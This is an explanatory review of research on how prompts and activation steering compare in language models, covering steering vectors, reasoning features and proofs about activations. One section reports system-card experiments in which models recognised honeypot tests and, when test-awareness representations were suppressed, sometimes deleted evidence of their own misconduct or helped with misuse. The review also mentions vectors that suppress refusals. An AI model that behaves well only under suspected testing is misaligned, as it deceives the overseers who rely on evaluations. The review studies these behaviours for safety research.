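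The next table shows how strongly replies displayed a trait, averaged over evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. The researchers estimated each steering method's score at the strength where its replies were as coherent as the prompted ones. Every vector in the table except difference in means was trained to imitate the prompt's activations.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
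|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
| Difference in means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Constant strength, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| PSR, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Constant strength, every layer | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| PSR, every layer | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |

Setting the steering strength for each token improved the score by 9 to 25 points when steering at a single layer. With vectors at every layer, adjusting the strength per token made little difference, and a constant strength was slightly better on the smallest model. The success compared with prompting therefore came mostly from imitating the prompt at every layer, and less from the probe.

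On AxBench, where replies must include an unrelated concept, PSR at every layer scored 1.120 on Gemma 2 9B and prompting scored 1.075. That lead is so small that repeating the test could reverse it. On Gemma 2 2B the lead was larger, 0.871 to 0.731, but the replies answered the request less well.

PSR was less successful on formatting instructions. When it was trained to imitate activations at every layer, Phi-3-mini followed 48.8% of these instructions and Gemma 2 9B followed 71.3%, compared with 72.5% and 85.7% with prompts. For several kinds of instruction, training hardly reduced the difference between the steered activations and the prompted ones. One direction per layer is probably too simple to reproduce what those prompts do. Some instructions also contain a detail that a fixed vector can't supply. For example, the method learns one vector for both "include two sections" and "include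 three sections", which need different replies.

Training PSR to make the correct reply more likely, without requiring it to match the prompt's activations, raised the Phi-3-mini score to 69.0%. When instructions containing such details were excluded, this version beat prompting on three of the four models. A method can therefore produce the prompted behaviour without closely copying the prompt's internal effects. According to the conference summary of *Steer Like the LLM*, the method handles single instructions, not full system prompts.

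### Starting to reason without the prompt

The prompt "Let's think step by step" leads a model to write intermediate results that it can use later. This phrase may be only one of several ways to trigger that behavior.

The simplest alternative is to change decoding, the procedure for choosing each token from the model's probabilities. Xuezhi Wang and Denny Zhou (2024) obtained written reasoning this way, without a prompt asking for it (cited in He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026, *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*). Changing decoding doesn't alter the weights or the question, so it can only bring out continuations to which the model already gives some probability.

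He et al. instead changed an activation. They used sparse autoencoders to compare features at the first token of replies to prompts that asked for a direct answer and prompts that asked for reasoning. They tested the features that differed most and chose one that improved answers. They then strengthened it only at the first generated token, while the prompt still asked for a direct answer. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, and the last column shows how much of the accuracy gap between direct answers and chain-of-thought prompting the feature recovered.

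| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer, steered | Chain-of-thought prompt | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5% | 73.3% | 79.3% | 89% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.7% | 88.8% | 96.1% | 85% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 7.9% | 60.6% | 59.7% | 102% |
| Qwen3 4B | 34.5% | 60.0% | 61.1% | 96% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.4% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 94% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.2% | 70.9% | 92.7% | 71% |

The steered replies contained written reasoning, though it was often shorter. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 53 tokens when steered, compared with 268 when prompted to reason. The models still benefited from working through the problem in text, and the intervention replaced only the request to do so.

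On GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, neither the feature nor the chain-of-thought prompt reliably helped. But Qwen3 4B's prompted replies averaged 510 tokens with very little variation, which suggests that a length limit cut most of them off before they reached an answer. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether reasoning helps on such questions.

### A reasoning feature or the word "Since"?

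A feature that starts reasoning might represent something like "this problem needs working out", or it might just favour a word that usually begins an explanation. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, provides evidence for the simpler explanation. Xie steered two Gemma 2 base models with a single feature, using a strength that faded over the first few tokens. (At a constant high strength, the smaller model wrote "Since Since Since".) Xie also tried adding one ordinary word to the end of the prompt:

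| GSM8K accuracy | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 5.8% | 22.3% |
| One added word ("Since" for 2B, "to" for 9B) | 16.4% | 48.7% |
| One feature | 16.8% | 49.1% |
| Eight worked examples with reasoning | 27.2% | 69.6% |

The features recovered a little over half of the gap between no steering and eight worked examples, but a single word did almost exactly as well. A difference-in-means vector made the larger model begin its replies with "First", and accuracy was again about the same as when Xie added "First" to the prompt.

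In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested supposed reasoning features in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They used the usual method of selecting features that were more active on reasoning than on other text. When they inserted a few of the words most associated with each feature into text without reasoning, 45% to 90% of the features became active, depending on the combination. For the rest, they used another model to write text without reasoning that activated the features, and to reword real reasoning so that the features stopped being active. No feature passed every test, and steering with a few of them changed benchmark scores very little.

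They also give a mathematical reason to expect this. Reasoning varies a lot, while a word like "wait" recurs in much the same form. Training penalizes a sparse autoencoder for using many features at once, so it can represent the recurring word with little penalty but may lose much of the variation in reasoning.

He and colleagues have some evidence that their features do more than detect particular words. In Llama 3.1 8B, they tested a prompt that asked the model to restate the problem using words like "First" and "Therefore" but without any calculations. This prompt activated the feature even less than a request for a direct answer did. They also suppressed 25 features in Qwen3 4B while it followed a chain-of-thought prompt. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 61.1% to 12.1%, though the replies stayed about as long. This shows that the model needs something in those activations to reason correctly,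 but suppressing them at every token could also have damaged other abilities that the calculations rely on.

The two groups are partly asking different questions. A feature can start reasoning by changing the first word of a reply, even if it plays no part in the arithmetic that follows. The steering results are good evidence that the feature triggers reasoning in this way, but they don't show that it represents reasoning.

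### Does training add the ability to reason?

A prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so the model must already be able to do whatever the prompt brings out. Training could either add new abilities or make the model better at using the ones it already has.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to make base models reason like the reasoning models trained from them. They sorted the sentences in each reasoning model's chains into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result. For each category, they trained a steering vector in the base model. The two models then worked together:

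1. Both models predict the next token. If they agree, the software uses that token.
2. If they disagree, the reasoning model's activations determine which category of step should come next.
3. The software adds the vector for that category to the base model's activations, and the base model writes the token.

The paper tests nine pairs of base and reasoning models, with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, on three sets of mathematics problems. Four of the reasoning models were trained by reinforcement learning, and steering their base models closed about 76% of the accuracy gap between the base and reasoning models. Another four were trained by distillation, that is, on reasoning written by a stronger model. The paper reports 11% for this group, but that figure fits its detailed results only if the group includes QwQ-32B, which had both kinds of training. The four distilled models alone average about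 8.5%.

Three of the reasoning models share the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, which scored about 70% on GSM8K by itself:

| Training | Steered base model, GSM8K | Reasoning model, GSM8K | Gap recovered, GSM8K | Gap recovered, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 95.5% | 97.2% | 94% | 60% |
| Distillation | 78.4% | 97.6% | 32% | 15% |
| Both (QwQ-32B) | 77.9% | 97.9% | 29% | 14% |

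The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use the kinds of reasoning it already has, while distillation also teaches new kinds. For the models trained by reinforcement learning, steering affected only 5–12% of tokens, so the base model wrote most of the text unaided. In tests on two of these pairs, replacing the vectors with random ones of the same length made the base models perform worse than they did without steering. Choosing the categories at random reduced the recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%.

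However, the base model had help from the reasoning model, which read every token and determined where to intervene and which kind of step to encourage. Knowing when to check a calculation is a large part of being good at mathematics, so the 76% includes a skill that came from training. The figure for distillation may be low only because the method failed to find good vectors for those models, as Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge.

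A smaller experiment shows how training might build on a representation already in the base model. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) studied backtracking, in which a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another. The researchers computed one steering vector from a base model's activations and another from those of a related reasoning model. Both vectors made the reasoning model backtrack, but neither had this effect on the base model. The base model already had the direction but did not use it to backtrack. In this case, training seems to have connected an existing representation to a new behaviour, which falls between selecting an old ability and adding an entirely new one.

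## Can prompts and internal interventions produce the same effects?

A user can make a model take on a persona it normally rejects by filling the prompt with examples of the persona's answers, and a researcher can do the same by adding a steering vector. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) proposes one formula that predicts the result of either method, or of both together.

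### Examples as evidence, steering as a change of prior

The formula comes from Bayes' rule, in which the strength of a belief depends on how likely it seemed beforehand (the prior) and how much better it fits the new evidence than the alternative does. On this account, examples in the prompt act as evidence that the conversation calls for the persona, while steering changes the prior.

The odds of the persona are the probability that the model gives the persona's answer divided by the probability that it doesn't. Taking the logarithm gives the log odds, which are 0 when the probability is 50%. In logarithms, Bayes' rule is a simple sum:

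log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

Here m is the steering strength and N is the number of examples. The constant b is the log odds with no steering and no examples, so it is negative for a persona that the model does not normally adopt. The constant a is the change in log odds per unit of steering strength, and γ scales the effect of the examples.

The remaining constant, α, makes each new example count for less than the one before. An ideal Bayesian would give every independent example the same weight, which would make α zero. The researchers added the discount because earlier measurements showed that models respond less and less to each extra example.

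The steering term is based on the assumption that the model represents the persona as a direction. If later layers detect the persona by taking a weighted sum of an activation's entries, adding a vector changes that sum by a fixed amount. Steering should therefore shift the log odds equally for every input.

Suppose a = 1, b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. The formula becomes m − 4 + √N, so the persona's answer becomes the more likely one once √N exceeds 4 − m. The threshold is 16 examples without steering, 9 with a steering strength of 1, and 4 with a strength of 2. The table gives the probability of the persona's answer.

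| Examples | m = 0 | m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 5% | 12% |
| 4 | 12% | 27% | 50% |
| 9 | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| 16 | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| 25 | 73% | 88% | 95% |

The first unit of steering adds 3 percentage points with no examples, but 23 points with nine. A vector that seems to have almost no effect in a short test could therefore change the model's answers in a long conversation, if the model is already close to switching its answers.

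### How well the formula fits

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama 3.1 8B with five personas, including narcissism and moral nihilism. They asked the model yes-or-no questions about whether it would say a given statement. For each persona, they combined 25 different numbers of examples, from 0 to 128, with 29 steering strengths. They averaged the model's probabilities over 100 random sets of examples for each combination, then fitted the formula's four constants to the averages.

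For steering strengths not used to fit the formula, the predicted and measured probabilities had a correlation of 0.98, averaged over the five personas. The formula also predicted how many examples it took to reach the switch, with a correlation of 0.97. Results were similar on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B, although the correlation for the switching point fell to 0.91 on Qwen.

This was a fairly easy test. Each round left out only about three neighbouring strengths, so the remaining data usually included strengths on either side. The probabilities also follow a smooth S-shaped curve with long flat ends, and other formulas with that shape might fit nearly as well. The result is good evidence that the effects of the two methods roughly add in log odds, but weaker evidence that the model computes anything like a prior.

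Most tests used small models and a choice between two answers, but the correlation was also 0.98 on Llama 3.1 70B and 0.96 on a task with three sentiment labels with swapped meanings. In that task, the vector pointed from one labelling scheme to another, so the underlying choice was still between two options. For personas that the model adopts readily, such as an interest in science, the correlation was lower, at 0.87.

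The formula predicts averages, not what the model will do with one particular set of examples. It also fails at high steering strengths, where the probability of the persona's answer drifts towards 50% even with many examples in the prompt. Steering had no clear effect on Phi-4-mini. Since the answers were single words, the tests provide little evidence about whether the two methods would produce similar paragraphs.

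In the illustration, 16 examples without steering and 4 examples with a steering strength of 2 both give a probability of 50%. The formula treats the two cases as equivalent, but the activations behind them could be very different. Bigelow and colleagues found a hint of this when they computed steering vectors from questions preceded by examples. Adding the first example sharply changed the vector's direction. When rescaled to the same length, the vectors computed with examples also steered more weakly than the one computed without them, and the researchers could not explain why.

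### Making one token do the work of two

Attention allows a more direct comparison because it is where a prompt has its effect. Adding a prompt token gives later tokens one more key and value to use. Zhu and Zhu prove that changing the activation of a token already in the text can have exactly the same effect on one attention head's output as adding a prompt token.

Suppose the user's text ends with a token that has a weight of 1 and a value of 2. (These are the weights before the head scales them to sum to one, and real values are vectors.) An added prompt token has a weight of 3 and a value of 6, and all the other tokens have a total weight of 4 and an average value of 1. The head's output is the weighted average:

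output with the prompt token = (1 × 2 + 3 × 6 + 4 × 1) / (1 + 3 + 4) = 3

Without the prompt token, the output would be 6/5 = 1.2. To restore it to 3, the researcher can make the existing token stand in for both. Its weight has to rise to 1 + 3 = 4, and its value to the weighted average of the two old values, which is (2 + 18)/4 = 5:

output with the steered token = (4 × 5 + 4 × 1) / (4 + 4) = 3

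Changing an activation affects both the token's value and its key, which determines its weight. The theorem therefore assumes that moving the activation in some direction changes the weight but not the value. The researcher first picks a change that gives the right value, then moves along this direction until the weight is also right. The assumption is mild for real heads because their value vectors have far fewer dimensions than the activations they come from, so many directions leave the value unchanged.

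The internal change needed to match a prompt's effect depends on the query, which comes from the attending token. For one prompt token and one steered token, the match stays exact as long as the query doesn't move along one or two particular directions. If it does move along them, the error grows at most in proportion to how far it moves. Longer prompts and more steered tokens restrict the query further. In tests on OLMo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, adding prompt tokens or steered tokens generally made the match worse.

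The theorem does not show that the whole model would behave the same way. A layer has many heads, and one change to an activation affects all of them. Zhu and Zhu construct a small layer with two heads where each head has a change that works, but no single change works for both. Mismatches between heads can cancel when the layer combines their outputs, but they are not guaranteed to.

The theorem also assumes that every other activation stays fixed. In a real model, a prompt token changes the activations of later tokens at one layer, which changes their queries, keys and values at the next layer. A researcher could look for a separate vector at each layer, but the paper doesn't prove that suitable ones exist. Once the prompted and steered runs generate different words, the text they process next also differs.

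For a safety instruction on OLMo 3 7B, the researchers solved for the change that best matched the prompt's effect across all heads. At every layer they checked, this change pointed partly in the same direction as an ordinary steering vector computed by difference in means. They call the two "highly correlated" in the main text but describe only partial alignment in the appendix.

### Steering a single token

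A prompt acts only through the text at the start, yet it can influence the whole reply. Perhaps a vector doesn't need to keep pushing either. Zhu and Zhu tested this with Prefix Steering, which adds an ordinary steering vector at the last token of the prompt, sometimes continues for the next four tokens, and then stops. (PrOSV also confines its vector to a few prompt tokens, but it needs a specially trained vector.)

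They tested two Qwen3 models and two OLMo 3 models, with 1.7 to 32 billion weights, on five tasks. The tasks were refusing harmful requests, writing positively, writing politely, ending a mathematics solution with the answer in a box, and ending one with the answer in plain text. They also measured accuracy on MATH-500 for the two formatting tasks and on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, for the other three.

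Steering only one or five tokens often gave much of the same control as steering the whole reply, and it lowered accuracy less. In one example, steering only the last prompt token led the model to begin its reply with "Sorry" and go on to refuse. The results on formatting tasks are more surprising, because the steering ended before the model started reasoning but still affected how it wrote the final answer. Gradually reducing the steering strength did not consistently work better than stopping all at once.

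A single steered token may need a stronger push to make up for the others. If attention weights stay fixed, the right strength depends on how much attention the token gets:

strength at one token = strength at every token × total weight of those tokens / weight of the one token

If two steered tokens have a quarter and three quarters of a head's attention, steering only the first takes four times the strength to match the effect of steering both. On OLMo 3 7B, the strength given by this formula produced a smaller average error in the head's output than the other strengths tested. It isn't necessarily the best strength in practice, since matching the effect of steering every token may also reproduce the damage that steering causes.

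Prompts still did well on positive writing, politeness and boxed answers, but steering gave stronger control on safety and plain-text answers. Models already tend to put mathematical answers in a box, so a prompt asking for plain text has to overcome that tendency. Zhu and Zhu suggest that steering is more useful when the requested behavior goes against what a model tends to do.

The researchers made the vector for each format from a prompt, by taking the difference in mean activations between mathematics problems with the formatting instruction and the same problems without it. The vector therefore held the instruction's average effect at the last token, but the researchers could make it stronger than the instruction, which may be why it worked better for plain text. The comparison also favoured steering in one respect, because the researchers tuned the layer and strength on 50 examples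 but used one short, fixed prompt for each task, such as "Respond politely and respectfully."

It isn't clear how the effect lasts after the steering stops. Later tokens can still attend to the steered token's keys and values, and they also depend on the first words of the reply, which the steering changed. These experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations.

### Why no prompt exactly reproduces a steered state

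A vector can sometimes replace a prompt, but *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, almost surely, no prompt produces exactly the same activation as steering does.

Prompts are countable, meaning that someone could in principle list them one after another, whereas activation space is continuous. A model with a vocabulary of 131,000 tokens has about 10^5,100 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. Each gives one activation at the last token of a given layer. These activations are separate points that together take up none of the space's volume, just as the whole numbers take up none of the length of a number line. An activation pushed in a random direction therefore has zero probability of landing on one of them.

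But real steering vectors aren't random. They come from the model they steer, so they might point from one reachable state to another. To address this, Mishra and colleagues take two prompts and compare the steered activation of the first with the ordinary activation of the second. The squared distance between them is a real-analytic function of the model's weights, a type of smooth function that is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. They then construct one setting of the weights where the two activations differ, which rules out the first case.

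Training starts from random weights, which have zero probability of falling in that exceptional set. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) had already proved that ordinary training doesn't move a model into such a set. They used this to show that, with probability one, two different prompts give different activations at the last token. Because there are only countably many pairs of prompts, the probability that even one pair gives the same activations is still zero. Exceptions are mathematically possible, but someone would have to build them on purpose. Nikolaou and colleagues found none in billions of comparisons on six models.

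Adding a vector made from a single pair of prompts can produce a state that a prompt also produces. Suppose the activation for "Love" is (3, 1) and the one for "Hate" is (1, 1). The vector is their difference, (2, 0), and adding it to the activation for "Hate" gives the activation for "Love". The theorem for difference-in-means vectors therefore requires at least two prompts on each side, so that the vector is a difference between averages rather than between the activations of two prompts. Another theorem shows that even if someone chooses a vector that matches a prompt's activation at one token, the steered activation at the next token will almost surely differ from the prompt's.

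The proof has a small gap when applied to chatbots. It assumes that no position holds the same token in every prompt on one side of the contrast, but chat formats normally begin every prompt with the same marker. The conclusion probably still holds, since the proof requires only one suitable setting of the weights and other settings should work.

Rounding is a more serious limit, because the theorem assumes exact numbers and computers store each number with a fixed number of bits. With 16 bits per entry, an activation of 4,096 entries can take at most 2^65,536 values. With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, there are more possible prompts than that once prompts reach about 3,900 tokens, so some long prompts must share an activation. Counting therefore can't rule out that some prompt reaches a particular steered state, though it doesn't show that one does. Mishra and colleagues say that their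 theorem doesn't cover rounding, but their tests gave similar results on a model compressed to four bits per weight.

### Searching for a matching prompt

Nobody can test every prompt, so the researchers ran two partial searches on Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Gemma 3 1B. They steered the models with one vector that suppresses refusals and another that produces an "evil" persona, using ten prompts for each.

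The first search used an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues that recovers a prompt from its activations. It tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one whose activation matches, and moves to the next position. The algorithm recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations, but when the activations were steered, it found no match even for the first token, on any model or prompt.

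The researchers then took the closest token at each position instead of requiring a match. This mostly rebuilt the original prompt, sometimes with small differences, and the model answered the rebuilt prompt as it would without steering. On Llama, raising the steering strength did not make a different prompt the closest one. The algorithm considers only prompts of the same length and requires a match from the first token onwards, so it can't find a prompt with an added instruction, which would be a more natural way to imitate steering.

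The second search allowed longer prompts, with up to 64 examples of steered replies before the question. The researchers measured how far the resulting activations were from the steered ones. On Llama, the distance increased with the number of examples, even though the model's behaviour became more like the steered behaviour at 32 and 64 examples. The distance rose less on the other two models. Mishra and colleagues conclude that examples and steering reach a similar result by different means, and that the formula by Bigelow and colleagues is a useful abstraction but doesn't describe the internal mechanism.

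The total distance between activations may obscure a change that the two methods share. Suppose the ordinary activation is (0, 0), the steered one is (3, 0), and the one with examples is (2, 4). The examples have moved the activation two thirds of the way along the steering vector, but also 4 units in another direction. Its distance from the steered activation has therefore grown from 3 to about 4.1. Dozens of examples change the topic, style and length of the text, so they are likely to move the activation far in other directions. Measuring only the movement along the steering vector would better test whether examples and steering change the same quantity.

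### Identical states, close states and the same behaviour

These results are compatible because they define "the same" differently. Bigelow and colleagues predict behaviour, and two runs can have the same probability of answering yes with quite different activations. Zhu and Zhu match the output of one head while holding everything else fixed. Mishra and colleagues rule out identical activations, but they would count even a millionth of a unit as a difference, which would normally have almost no effect on the next token.

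The impossibility proof therefore leaves open whether a prompt can come close to a steered state, and whether it can produce the same behaviour. Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, tested both by steering models to answer English questions in German. Akar added a steering vector only at the few formatting tokens between the user's message and the reply, then searched for 20 tokens that, when added to the end of the user's message, would bring the activations at those formatting tokens as close as possible to the steered ones at four layers.

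Using the steered activations as the search target was a good way to find text with the same effect as the steering vector. On Gemma 2 2B, the vector produced German answers to 27 of 30 questions, and the added text, found by a separate search for each question, did so for 26. On Qwen3-1.7B, the added text worked for 29 of 30. Searching instead for text that made a fixed German sentence likely, without a steering vector, worked for only 11 questions on Gemma and 25 on Qwen.

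The activations got closer to the target during the search but did not reach it. This fits the impossibility proof, though a search over 20 tokens could miss a perfect match even if one existed. Akar succeeded where the other searches failed, partly because the goal was easier. The activations only had to come close to the target at a few positions just before the reply, rather than match it at every position from the first token on.

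A prompt's success also depended on more than how close it came to the steered activations. In another experiment, Akar searched for a single text that would make the model answer many different questions in German. The resulting text was mostly unreadable and produced German answers to 73% of new questions on Gemma 2 2B. When GPT-5.5 rewrote the text into readable language halfway through the search, this rose to 97%, although the final distance from the steered activations was about the same. The readable version also worked on every question on Gemma 2 9B, probably in part because it acted as an ordinary instruction.

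German is an easy case because a prompt can ask for it directly. The match was weaker for the other behaviour Akar tested, so a vector's effect may be much harder to reproduce with a prompt when no short instruction describes it.

Even two prompts with the same purpose don't have identical effects. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) told Qwen2.5-7B to love a certain animal and then had it write only sequences of numbers. They prove that, under mild conditions, no other prompt would fit an unlimited supply of these replies as well as the original. Different prompts therefore give some replies slightly different probabilities, even when the replies have nothing to do with animals.

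In practice, other wordings came close to the effect of the original prompts. The researchers searched for prompts that made the number sequences likely, and 18 of the 20 they recovered named the right animal. With these prompts, the model gave that animal as its favourite 88% of the time on average, compared with 98% for the originals, so someone who asked only about favourite animals might hardly notice the difference.

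Identical text can also come from clearly different activations. Mishra and colleagues put a steered reply into the prompt of Llama-3.2-1B and told the model to copy it. The model reproduced the reply word for word, but its activations at those words did not match the steered ones. This isn't surprising, since copying a text and composing it under steering are different tasks, but it shows that matching text is weak evidence of matching activations.

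None of these studies identifies a behaviour that a steering vector can produce and no prompt can. Mishra and colleagues come closest, with a model that developers had specially trained to keep refusing harmful requests. Steering usually made it comply, but the one simple text attack they tried never did. Another prompt might have worked, and a failed search for one wouldn't prove that none exists.

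## What can behaviour and interventions tell us about mechanism?

A model can produce the same text from quite different activations, so we can't tell from the text alone which process produced it. Philosophers of science call this problem underdetermination. If two explanations predict the same observations, those observations give no reason to prefer either.

Suppose "Let's think step by step" raises a model's accuracy on word problems by 30 points. The model might rely on the intermediate results it writes. It might only need extra tokens, and do the real calculation out of sight while it writes them. Or the phrase might make it imitate a maths textbook, in which case it would do just as well if it gave the answer first and the working afterwards. Call any two of these mechanisms A and B. By Bayes' rule,

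odds of A over B after the test = odds before the test × P(gain | A) / P(gain | B)

If both mechanisms make the gain equally likely, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. Testing another 10,000 problems in the same way won't change them either.

### Experiments that exclude a mechanism

To tell possible mechanisms apart, a researcher needs a test whose result depends on which one is at work. Wei and colleagues ran two such tests in 2022. In one, they had models write dots instead of reasoning, and in the other, they had models give the answer before the reasoning.

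| Mechanism | Do dots help? | Does reasoning help after the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses the results it writes | No | No |
| The model only needs extra tokens | Yes | No |
| The prompt only sets a textbook style | No | Yes |
| **Observed** | No | No |

Only the first mechanism fits both results, and the researchers never looked inside a model. (Some recent models do gain from filler tokens, so extra tokens may be part of the explanation for them.)

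Cognitive scientists have long inferred mechanisms from behaviour, because they can seldom alter a chosen state in a human brain. In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of block figures and asked whether both had the same shape. Their response time rose linearly with the angle between the figures, by about a second for every 60 degrees. Someone who compared features that don't depend on orientation, such as the number of bends, would take equally long at every angle, so the result counts strongly against that process. It fits the idea that people rotate a mental image at a steady speed.

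Behavioural experiments can rule out many mechanisms, but the remaining ones may predict the same result on every test that anyone has thought of. In 1978 the psychologist John Anderson argued that response times could not settle whether people hold something like a picture in mind or a set of statements, because a suitable process working on statements could produce the same times.

### A model that recognises tests

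Behavioural tests are especially weak when one possible mechanism is that the model recognises tests. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test would get the same score as one that behaves well everywhere.

Anthropic faced this problem in the *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), its report on the model's abilities and risks. Its 100 artificial scenarios, called honeypots, tempted the model to do something wrong. In one, the model worked for a company and could delete evidence of its own misconduct during a maintenance window, when nobody would log the deletion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did nothing wrong in any of them, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11%. But the new model remarked in more than 80% of its replies that the scenario looked like a test.

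The researchers also examined the model's internal features, using a sparse autoencoder to compare an early training checkpoint with the final model. Features for fake or fictional content were among the ten whose activity on misbehaviour tests had increased most.

They then chose 14 vectors that might represent the idea of a test. Ten were autoencoder features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". They steered the model away from each vector at every token and used trial and error to find strengths that had a visible effect without garbling the text. They excluded garbled replies from the results.

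Suppressing any of the 14 vectors made the model mention tests less often. It still never misbehaved when some of the vectors were suppressed, but with most of the others it misbehaved in 1–5% of the scenarios. The highest rate was 8–9%. As a control, the researchers suppressed ten randomly chosen autoencoder features at the same strength. This reduced mentions of tests less than suppressing the vectors did, and the model never misbehaved, in about 1,000 runs if each random feature was tested on all 100 scenarios. The increase in misbehaviour was therefore not simply an effect that any intervention of that strength has on this model.

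The effect depended heavily on the set of scenarios:

| Scenarios | Mentions a test, unsteered | Misbehaves, unsteered | Misbehaves, vectors suppressed | Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100) | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage (50) | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

In the scenario about deleting evidence, the unsteered model refused without mentioning a test. When the researchers suppressed a vector for the difference between testing and conversation, the model did its routine work and then deleted the files. Anthropic takes this as a sign that awareness of a test can affect a reply even when the model doesn't mention the test.

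The score of 0 out of 100 suggested that the model would not do these things, but the internal experiment indicated that some of its good behaviour depended on representations related to tests. The 8–9% rate is not an estimate of how often the model misbehaves in real use, because suppression might have removed only some of these representations or damaged something else.

Behavioural evidence also helps to limit how much we attribute to test awareness. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) points out in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* that the model improved even on the evaluations that contained nothing to distinguish them from ordinary use. A model can't adapt to a test it can't recognise, so awareness was probably not the main cause of the improvement.

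### Later versions of the experiment

Anthropic repeated the suppression experiment on several models in 2026. According to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), suppression modestly increased that model's cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts, but had limited effects on other evaluations. Anthropic suggested that the model might help with misuse more often in real use than in tests. Alternatively, considering whether a request is a test might be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would also do this with real users.

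The intervention can't show which interpretation is right, because suppression would increase cooperation with misuse under either one. Measuring the same representations during real attempts at misuse could help. If they are about as active there as in the tests, the safeguard probably works in real use too. Mowshowitz says testing this shouldn't be very difficult.

Claude Mythos Preview showed a similar pattern in April. According to Hugo Bowne-Anderson's summary, *Evaluation Awareness*, suppression made the model cooperate more with misuse but hardly affected deception or power-seeking, and the model still misbehaved less than unsteered Opus 4.6. Suppression affected deception more in Claude Opus 4.7 than in earlier models, and Anthropic said that this needed further work, as longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* reports. In June, Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reported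 that the model's internal representations could largely distinguish evaluations from real use, but that this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly.

By September the company was also using a tool that translates activations into English. Its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) describes a simulated conversation, lasting many months, with a user who had become dependent on the model. The model behaved well, and neither side mentioned grading, but at several points the tool's translations of its activations referred to a graded exercise, once as a "reward-model scoring example". In other transcripts the translations indicated that the model believed it was being tested on whether it would refuse, yet it complied, so awareness of a test evidently doesn't always lead to better behaviour. These findings come from reading activations in an early version of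 the model, mostly on transcripts that monitoring had already flagged, so they don't show how common such states are or whether they caused the behaviour.

### Where a fact is and where to change it

Interventions can mislead too. The layer that seems to hold a fact may not be the best place to change it. A common way to find that layer is causal tracing, a form of activation patching. The researcher adds random noise to the activations for "Eiffel Tower" until the model no longer outputs "Paris" as its location, and then restores the original activations one place at a time. If restoring the activations at one place brings back "Paris", that place seems to hold the fact.

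Peter Hase and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared tracing results with the success of editing the weights at different layers. The strength of a fact's tracing result at a layer gave almost no information about how well an edit there would work, and edits could succeed at layers where tracing had found little.

This makes sense because the two experiments answer different questions. Tracing tests which activations can restore an answer after damage. Editing tests where new information can override the old, and a fact that passes through many layers can be overridden at any of them. Many earlier studies had confirmed a location by editing there and checking that the output changed. Hase and colleagues point out that this doesn't show that the edit was necessary for the change, that it was the best one available, or that edits work better where tracing is stronger.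 Similarly, a steering vector may work best at layer 15 even if the model computes the concept elsewhere.

### A patch that uses an unused path

A patch can also change the output through a path that the model doesn't normally use. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues (2023) explain how this can happen when a researcher copies only one direction of an activation from one run to another.

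Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is 1 for positive film reviews and −1 for negative ones, but it has no effect on later layers. Changing the second would affect later layers, but it is 0 for every ordinary review. Copying the whole activation from a positive review, (1, 0), into a negative one, (−1, 0), changes only the first entry, so the model's output stays the same.

Now suppose the researcher copies only the part along the diagonal direction d = (1, 1)/√2. The difference between the two activations is Δ = (2, 0), and the patched activation is

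h' = h + (d·Δ)d = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second entry is now 1, and the output changes. The direction combines an entry the model ignores with one it never uses on reviews, so it only appears to carry the review's sentiment. Makelov and colleagues think such directions are likely to exist in any large activation space. They also argue that this helps explain why editing can succeed where tracing finds no fact.

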